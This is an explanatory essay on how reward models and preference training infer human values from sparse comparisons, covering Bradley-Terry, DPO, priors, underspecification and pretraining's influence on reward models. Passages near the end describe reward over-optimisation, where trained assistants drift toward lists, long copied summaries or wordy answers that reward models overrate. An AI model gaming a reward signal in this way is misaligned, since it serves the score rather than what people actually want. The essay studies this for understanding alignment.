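# Whose priors fill the gaps when AI models infer preferences from sparse feedback

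## How models learn from preferences, and what a prior is

Developers teach AI language models what people want largely through comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. From many such choices, a developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score meant to match what the judges would have thought of it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer, which had trained both on the same preference data, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Yet one scored variants of "Love"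 highest, while the other scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The data that both models shared cannot explain why they differ, but the developer built one from Google's Gemma language model and the other from Meta's Llama. To understand what settles a question that human judgements leave open, and whose views the result reflects, we need to know what happens to a model before and after people judge its answers.

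### From predicting text to answering people

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, and produces a whole answer by repeating that step (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the network is trained to make these predictions on a huge corpus of books, web pages, forum threads and code. Predicting this text well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model must have learned multiplication. Similarly, continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires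 some representation of what each of them wants.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If the document is a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer or more questions. All later training that turns a base model into an assistant is called fine-tuning, or post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies prompts with example answers and the model learns to imitate the answers.

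The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 model family, which gives a sense of the relative size of the stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering was then trained on about 2.27 million SFT examples. Other language models wrote the reasoning in those examples, and generally the answers too. In 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, developers typically used about ten thousand SFT examples, and people wrote most of them.

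### Preference data

Imitation is a limited way to teach a model what people want. Good example answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct answer to write down. Both people and AI judges find it far easier to compare answers and tell good from bad than to produce a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind the method.

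Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example from PRISM, a public collection of preference judgements, in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the longer reply. The record contains only the prompt, the two answers and the user's choice, without the reason for it. The choice shows only that the user preferred one answer to the other, so both could have been poor. Some developers ask annotators, the people who judge the answers, how strongly they prefer one, on a scale of up to eight points. Lambert notes that in practice developers still reduce this rating to an either/or choice before training the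 reward model.

The judge doesn't have to be a person, and sometimes there is no judge at all. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 preference pairs by taking the "chosen" answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the "rejected" answer from a much smaller one in the same family. They treated the larger model's answer as better without anyone comparing the two. When developers do train a model on human judgements, outsiders can seldom inspect them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it.

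### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, remove the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects such numbers to choices between two answers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

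Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The Llama-based model from the opening case gave "freedom" a score of 3.359 and "love" a score of 2.281. The difference is 1.078, and sigmoid(1.078) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick "freedom" over "love" about three times out of four. The same model gave "LOVE", in capitals, a score of 3.250, which lowers the predicted probability of picking "freedom" to 53%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

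In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the training algorithm adjusts the network until the formula gives the recorded choices the highest probability it can. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Nearly everything in the network except the new last layer was already there before this training began.

### Two ways to train on preferences

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to train the language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in fitted to limited data, optimizing for its scores without restraint leads to high-scoring answers that read badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from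 the score, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the same model just after SFT.

The alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as RLHF, high reward with a KL penalty, and asked what a model that met it perfectly would look like. In such a model, they showed, one can read the reward of an answer off the probabilities:

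r(answer) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The full expression has one more term, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the differences between rewards, which are all that Bradley-Terry needs. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the language model directly on the recorded choices. Suppose β is 0.5 and the model now gives the preferred answer twice the probability the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer half. The gap in implied reward is then 0.5 × log 4, about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-in-three chance that an annotator prefers the first answer. Training widens the gap, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO still measures every change against the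 reference model, whose probability is in the denominator.

Both methods remain in use. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The largest companies use many more rounds of training. A growing share of their reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Preferences matter most where no such check is possible.

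### Bayes' rule and the word "prior"

A prior is what a learner favours before it sees the evidence. The term comes from Bayes' rule, which prescribes how to revise beliefs. The learner multiplies the prior plausibility of each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose four in five users of a programming assistant are beginners and the rest are experts. A new user mentions a "race condition", a phrase that half of the experts would use but only a tenth of the beginners. Multiplying each group's share of users by its probability of using the phrase gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "beginner" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for "expert". After rescaling, the odds of beginner to expert have moved from 80:20 to 44:56. If the user had mentioned the weather, which both groups do equally often, the odds would have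 stayed at 80:20. Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis leaves the prior unchanged. The same is true of a gap in the feedback, which is a type of prompt, answer or user trait on which the feedback has no bearing.

"Prior" on its own is ambiguous in this field, because a learner can be uncertain about several different things. Four matter for preferences.

A prior over answers is the set of probabilities that the reference model already gives to each possible answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is exactly what Bayes' rule gives when the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. An answer that the reference model almost never gives therefore needs a very high reward to become common. Real training runs only approximate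 this ideal result.

A prior over reward functions assigns a plausibility to each scoring rule that could lie behind people's choices, before any comparisons are seen. Any finite set of comparisons fits many such rules. A statistician could state the prior explicitly and apply Bayes' rule, an approach that Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches alongside maximum likelihood. Standard reward-model training has no explicit prior, but the network it starts from acts as one in a looser sense, because it influences which of the fitting rules the training arrives at. The "Love" and "Freedom" example involves a prior in this looser sense.

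A model may also have a prior over characters. In pretraining it learns to continue the words of doctors, trolls, novelists' villains and film robots. Marks and colleagues argue that fine-tuning picks out and refines one such persona, "the Assistant", the character users normally talk to. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the prior is the range of personas the model has before fine-tuning, some more likely than others. They offer this as a useful mental model and say they are unsure how complete it is, so it is less firmly established than the theorem about answers.

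Last, a prior over users is what an assistant assumes about a user, such as their age, country, expertise, taste and politics, before they have revealed much. The 80:20 split between beginners and experts was one example. Nobody writes these numbers down for a real assistant, so researchers have to infer them from how it behaves.

All four come in large part, but not entirely, from pretraining. The reference model has usually been through SFT, and developers often build reward models from networks that have already had some fine-tuning, as Christian and colleagues did with Gemma and Llama models in their controlled experiments. Isolating the part that comes from pretraining itself, the pretrained prior, requires separate evidence.

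### Many annotators, or one user

These priors operate in two settings, training and deployment. In training, a developer pools the judgements of many annotators and uses them to change the parameters of one model that serves all users. In deployment, the parameters stay fixed, and an assistant infers what a particular user wants from the conversation so far, perhaps with notes saved from earlier ones. Priors over answers, reward functions and characters apply mainly in training. The assistant also acquires its prior over users in training, but uses it in deployment.

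The settings also differ in what counts as a right answer. The basic Bradley-Terry model assumes one scoring rule behind all the choices. Liu and colleagues object that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that it is unclear whether a reward model should estimate an average, the view of some subgroup, or a separate rule for each person. If half the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting scores for A and B are equal, even though no annotator is indifferent. In deployment the target is clearer, since there is one user with one set of wishes, but there is very little evidence of what those wishes are.

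Feedback is sparse in training even when the raw counts look large. Lambert calls preference data "sparse in count relative to the complexity it begins to represent". Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows some 16 billion different two-token replies to a single prompt, and an annotator sees two. An either/or choice carries at most one bit of information, so the choices on 200,000 pairs would fit in 25 kilobytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model at 23.7 terabytes. This comparison leaves out the text of the answers, which also teaches a model something, but the same paper counts only 45 billion tokens in all of Olmo 3's post-training, less than 1% of the pretraining total. A reward model also learns little from a pair in which one answer is obviously better,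 because the result was predictable. Collecting more human judgements is expensive, and Lambert puts a small contract with a data supplier at around $500,000.

In deployment, information about preferences is scarce because people tell an assistant about their task but rarely about themselves. A user who asks for a quick vegetarian dinner has ruled out meat and long recipes, but has given no information about budget, spice, religion or whether anyone else is eating. The assistant must still propose a particular dish. It can ask a question first, which uses up some of the user's patience, or it can rely on its assumptions about people who ask for quick vegetarian dinners.

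## What preference comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model in training has only a fixed set of comparisons to learn from, whereas the assistant that has to propose a vegetarian dinner can ask about the budget. Usually, a great many scoring rules would reproduce those comparisons equally well.

The general term for this is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data, set aside for testing). They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 3, for instance, has infinitely many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. Models that do equally well on held-out data can still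 behave very differently on other inputs.

To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system repeatedly, changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed. They then gave the models stress tests, inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. Stress-test results varied between runs in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, even though held-out performance did not.

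Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data, where the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A copy retrained on the same data would learn that rule again. In an underspecified problem, the data favour none of the competing rules, so something else breaks the tie. In the random-seed experiments, it was chance. A reward model starts from a network already trained on trillions of tokens of text, which makes the tie-breaker much less random.

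### A reward with one untested weight

Suppose an annotator's judgements depend on two features of an answer, its accuracy and its deference, meaning how far it goes along with the user's own opinion:

reward = w1 × accuracy + w2 × deference

The learner has to estimate the two weights. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the annotator picks answer A over answer B is

sigmoid(w1 × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + w2 × (deference of A − deference of B)).

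Suppose that in every comparison the two answers are equally deferential and differ only in accuracy. The second term is then always zero, so the recorded choices have the same probability whether w2 is 5, 0 or −5. More comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

Two learners might apply Bayes' rule with different priors over reward functions. The first expects w2 to be about +1, and the second expects about −1. Both treat the weights as independent, so learning about w1 doesn't change their estimates of w2. After training, they agree on w1 and predict held-out comparisons from the same source equally well, but neither has changed its estimate of w2. They then choose between two equally accurate answers, one of which is one unit more deferential. Using its best estimate of w2, the first learner picks the more deferential answer with probability sigmoid(1), or 73%, and the second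 does so with probability sigmoid(−1), or 27%.

Ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not avoid the problem. It changes a weight only when doing so makes the recorded choices more probable, so w2 stays at whatever value it had when training began. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which would pull w2 towards zero and so act as a prior belief that people are indifferent to deference.

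The assumption of independence matters as much as the starting values. Let each learner instead believe that the two weights tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances. A learner might have picked up such a belief from text in which the people who care most about accuracy also care about courtesy. For normally distributed priors, the rule for updating one weight on news about the other is

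change in w2 = correlation × (standard deviation of w2 / standard deviation of w1) × change in w1.

If the comparisons show that w1 is 2 above its prior mean, the estimate of w2 rises by 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. The first learner moves from +1 to +2.6 and now picks the deferential answer 93% of the time. The second moves from −1 to +0.6 and picks the deferential answer 65% of the time, having previously favored the other one. Both learners become more confident, since the variance of w2 falls by 64%. Yet no annotator has expressed any view about deference. With a correlation of −0.8, the same comparisons would have lowered both estimates by 1.6.

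A learner needs some assumption about which traits go together to draw any conclusion about unseen cases, so such leaps are not a defect in themselves. Their accuracy depends on whether the annotators' values are correlated in the way the learner assumes, which these comparisons cannot settle.

In a real dataset, the two features would more often vary together than one would stay constant. If the more accurate answer is always more deferential by the same amount, the comparisons determine only the sum w1 + w2. When the sum is 2, the pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −1) fit equally well, and the last describes someone who dislikes deference. Theorists often rule out such cases by assumption. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which studies rewards built from weighted features like this one, explicitly assumes that the weights cannot change in any direction without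 affecting the likelihood. Even then, a finite dataset may fail to cover every direction. A developer who suspected the gap could close it by collecting pairs that differ in deference, but it is hard to know which of thousands of features to vary.

### What perfect data would settle

Even with better comparisons than those in the example, the data can leave the reward undetermined. Researchers first studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the full set of reward functions that fit a given optimal behaviour. The set is large and always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since every behaviour is then optimal, as Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Ng and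 Russell therefore added their own criteria, favouring rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. Both criteria are sensible, but they come from the designers and not from the person being observed.

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. Later work narrows down the reward further by assuming that the person chooses better actions more often but not always, and by observing them in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, under this assumption, observing the person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. So does observing them under two different discount factors, which set how much less someone values later rewards than immediate ones. One environment with one discount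 factor is not enough, however long the learner watches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 proof that adding a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it never changes the behaviour.

Comparisons can reveal more about a person's rewards than watching their behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards can be distinguished using each kind of data. In their most favourable case, annotators compare every pair of short stretches of behaviour infinitely often and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The comparisons then determine the reward of every step that can occur.

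An annotator who always picked the better option would reveal only a ranking. One who makes more mistakes on close calls also reveals the size of the gaps between options, since a 75% preference implies a larger difference than a 53% preference. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

No preference dataset comes close to meeting these conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, for language models, Bradley-Terry and DPO identify differences in reward only across the range of answers that annotators compared. The theory offers no guarantee outside that range. Skalse and colleagues note that when the situations a system can reach in use are very different from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's "inductive bias", the tendencies it brings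 to its data.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless in a given application if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result there. Two learners that fit the same data but draw opposite conclusions about deference will choose the same answers when the options are equally deferential, but they will choose differently when a user states a mistaken opinion and the possible replies vary in how far they go along with it.

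Disagreement among people leaves another gap, even for answers that annotators have compared many times. Suppose three quarters of them prefer A to B. A might be far better on average while people's valuations vary widely, or slightly better while people nearly agree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) represents each answer's reward by a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine both. The paper proposes also asking whether a single answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The responses to these two questions together determine the mean and standard deviation.

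### Telling preferences from mistakes

These results all assume a known link between what people want and what they choose, but people make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that took this behaviour at face value would conclude that the student preferred to lose sleep trying to meet the deadline and then miss it.

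A learner cannot infer a person's reward function and mistakes together from behaviour without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person by two components, a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

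The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, and most of the paper argues that this does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants only to perform exactly these actions, and does so perfectly.
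- The person wants to avoid exactly these actions, and fails every time.

Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the reward and the planner both have the opposite sign. In the two-weight example, annotators who pick the more deferential answer 73% of the time might value deference at +1 and choose sensibly, or they might equally value it at −1 and systematically choose the answer they like less.

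Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about mirror images, assuming a programming language in which operations such as negation are short to write. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that human biases take a lot of information to describe, that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating motives from errors.

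None of this establishes the comparison the argument depends on. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might contain the person's real motives. The argument may also prove too much. Physics has absurd explanations of the same kind, such as an empty initial universe plus a law that lists every event that will ever happen, yet physicists still make good use of simplicity.

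These objections don't rule out the mirror image. A learner that only predicts choices can use either explanation, but a system that acts on the inferred reward will pursue the opposite of what the person wants if it picks the wrong one. Assuming that people tend to choose what they value rules out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of premise a "normative assumption" and argue that it cannot come from observing behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

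Attempts to supply the missing assumptions have had limited success. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built particular biases into the learner's model of the person, including false beliefs and a tendency to give in to nearby temptations. Their method infers preferences and biases together, but a handful of actions often fits several explanations. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the biases from data, assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption still allowed the mirror image, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks.

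In tests with simulated agents moving around a grid, learning the agents' biases worked better than relying on a wrong assumption about them. But the learned planner was a neural network that planned only approximately, and the resulting inaccuracy reduced performance by much more than learning the biases improved it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour too complex to capture fully in practice.

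The Bradley-Terry model used in reward-model training makes its own normative assumption, that annotators usually pick the answer they value more and that their errors are random. This rules out the possibility that they usually pick the answer they value less. It also means that any consistent habit is treated as a preference. If tired annotators tend to choose the longer answer without reading it, the reward model learns that people prefer longer answers.

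### Answers that annotators never see

In practice, many gaps arise before annotators judge any answers. Annotators choose between answers that language models wrote, so they cannot choose a kind of answer that the models did not produce. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, no comparison will contain it, and religious comfort will be in the same position as w2.

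To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed representative samples of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 in total. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them. Each prompt came with four answers: two that expressed opposite values, one balanced answer, and one default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Most prompts tested one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

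People in every country varied widely around a balanced midpoint. The researchers then had 21 leading language models answer the same prompts in English and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the values in the answers. Nearly all the models' average scores were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of participants were at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension.

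The 41% figure deserves some caution because people and models were measured differently. Each participant's score is based on roughly 14 relevant choices, minus any where they picked the default answer, whereas each model answered every prompt 20 times, so some of the spread among people is chance. People also chose from a set of answers designed to include extremes, while the models wrote their own.

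A second measurement avoids both problems and is more relevant to preference data. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model by the usual method of independent sampling and checked which values appeared. On average across models, only 15% of the sets contained any answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably widen the range of values, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

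Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach models each of the four value orientations using prompts from PRISM, the collection that contains the question about South Africa's president. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning all worked poorly when the candidate answers were sampled independently, even when 21 different models had written them.

All of the methods did substantially better when the researchers instead asked a single model to write four candidate answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models evidently could write such answers but did not by default, so the missing comparisons reflect the candidate-writing models' prior over answers, which for assistants like these comes from fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

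Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. It includes the annotators' explanations, which most preference records lack, for 44% of the judgements. The dataset still covers only the kinds of diversity that a model produces when asked for it.

### Principles that conflict or do not apply

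Developers can also write down what they want, as a list of principles for judges to apply. A principle such as "when answers are equally accurate, prefer the less deferential one" would settle the two-weight example at once. Real lists are more general, and Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often they determine a choice. For any pair of answers, they distinguish three cases:

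- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** two principles favour different answers. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" better fits a principle of referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

"AI Alignment at Your Discretion" applied 21 principles to two public datasets of safety-related comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles were the "seed" statements that the organisers of an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, had used to start a public consultation. GPT-4o judged which answer, if any, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs, and in the rest they either agreed or favoured neither answer. When the principles conflict or favour neither answer, the annotator's own priorities decide the outcome.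 Adding principles doesn't reliably help, since a new principle that resolves some cases of indifference is likely to create new conflicts.

Even when the principles agreed on which response was better, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators had not been given the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely told its annotators to follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also read a phrase like "reject cruelty" differently from a person. Still, the figures show that a list of reasonable principles is a poor guide to what annotators rewarded.

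The researchers used the pairs of responses where principles conflicted to work out which principles annotators usually favored. HH-RLHF annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness or free speech, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm. Reward models trained on those choices recovered much of this order. A Llama-based model ranked 14% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators, and a Mistral-based model 21%.

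Buyl and colleagues then trained language models against these reward models, but the training had no detectable effect on how the language models ranked the principles. The Llama model, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, disagreed with the annotators on 69% of pairs of principles before this training and 71% after it. The Mistral model disagreed on 39% before and 44% after. Both changes are within the margin of error. In the test, each model judged between two answers, whereas the training had rewarded it for writing good ones, and a model may improve at writing without changing how it judges.

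## The reward model: how its starting network scores what annotators never judged

In the two-weight example, w2 kept the value it had when training began, because no comparison affected it. A real reward model has billions of weights, and almost all of them come from a language model that already encodes which words and ideas go together. Those associations determine how a judgement about one answer affects the scores of answers that nobody judged.

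### From representation to score

Given a prompt and an answer, a language model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, the hidden representation of the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. A reward model's new last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score(answer) = u · h(answer)

Here h is the representation and u is the list of weights.

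Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what a single comparison does to the score of an answer that was not part of it. They assumed that training changes u and leaves the representations alone. If an annotator prefers A to B, the score of some other answer C then changes by

step size × error × (h(C) · h(A) − h(C) · h(B)),

where the error is the probability that the model had given to the annotator picking B. Each product measures how similar two representations are, so C's score rises if the network represents C as more like A than like B. The annotator supplies only the choice between A and B. The similarities come from the starting network.

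A developer might train two reward models, each built on a different network, on an annotator's preference for a clear recipe over a muddled one. In the first network, "love" is more similar to the clear recipe than to the muddled one by 0.6, and "freedom" by 0.1. In the second, these figures are swapped. With a step size of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, the comparison raises the first model's score for "love" by 0.03 and for "freedom" by 0.005, while the second model's score rises by 0.005 for "love" and 0.03 for "freedom". Over tens of thousands of comparisons about recipes, code and travel plans, these changes can add up to a firm ranking of two words that no annotator compared. If C is equally similar to the preferred and rejected answers in every pair, its score never changes, so it is in the same position as w2.

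Developers usually train the whole network, so the representations change too. This adds terms to the formula that are harder to interpret, but Razin and colleagues trained every parameter in their experiments and still got the results the simpler theory predicts.

Developers usually want a reward model to use this knowledge from its starting network. In one experiment, researchers trained reward models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. When tested on paraphrases that used different words, the reward models ranked every pair correctly, because their starting networks already represented the paraphrases as similar in meaning to the originals. The implicit rewards that DPO computes from a language model's probabilities ranked only 2% of the pairs correctly. Those rewards depend on particular tokens, and making one word more probable can make its synonyms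 less probable. On a large dataset of ordinary chat, the reward models again did better than the implicit rewards on paraphrases and translations, but they had no clear advantage when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

Skills carry over from the starting network too. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models from various networks and tested them on picking the one good answer out of four. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is known for its mathematical ability, got 71.6% of the mathematics questions right. One built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, ten times larger, got 69.9% after training on the same preference data. Earlier fine-tuning of the starting network also matters. On the same data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 72.8 across the benchmark, against 64.9 for one built on the base model.

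### Same corpus, different seeds

Questions about what people value have no answer key, so the starting network's influence is harder to see there. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), where they applied the random-seed test for underspecification to reward models. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and which sample of the corpus the model read. They then fine-tuned each network into a reward model five times, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

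One task was judging summaries of Reddit posts, and another was judging how helpful an assistant's replies were. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Eisenstein and colleagues then had a separate language model write 16 answers to each prompt, and checked how often two reward models scored the same answer highest. Two models would agree 6% of the time by chance.

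| Task | Size (parameters) | Held-out accuracy | Same top answer, same pretraining seed | Same top answer, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5% | 58% | 41% |
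| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2% | 55% | 44% |

Models from different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time in every row. The fine-tuning seed also matters, since models that shared a pretraining run still disagreed on 30 to 45% of prompts. Changing the pretraining seed adds less disagreement at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million, but still adds 11 to 17 percentage points.

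These differences matter more the harder a developer optimises. With the largest models, using a reward model to select the best of 64 candidate summaries per prompt raised the average score on that reward model from 0.67 to 2.88. The selected summaries averaged 2.63 on reward models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 on those from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one reward model and the network behind it. The reward models' rankings of new outputs also diverged as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

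### What averaging can remove

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores, so that an answer one model overrates by accident gets a more reasonable combined score. But under Bradley-Terry, each model's scores can include a different arbitrary constant, so the median across models means little. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

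"Helping or Herding?" compared ensembles of five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, with ensembles whose members shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes. With 64 candidate summaries, the top choice of a single reward model beat an ordinary output 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one that spanned five runs raised it to 90.0%. When PaLM 2, a general language model, judged instead, both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. Varying the pretraining run still gave an advantage for summaries, but for helpfulness the two kinds did not differ significantly. Gleave and Irving had reported in 2022 that reward ensembles did not help, and suspected this was because all their models started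 from the same pretrained network.

An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members make, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. When they used an ensemble to train an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. On a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. On a third, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. Ensembles tend to capture uncertainty near their training examples, but reinforcement learning pushes a model's answers far from those examples, where all five reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

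The five pretraining runs also used the same corpus, so averaging would not remove anything they all learned from it. But shared mistakes can come from the preference data instead. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models used to predict human preferences on pairs of answers that differed in one superficial feature. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, and the paper traces such habits to the training data of widely used reward models. That explanation fits the long summaries, since annotators had slightly favoured longer ones, but it fits the lists less well, since annotators had not favoured lists.

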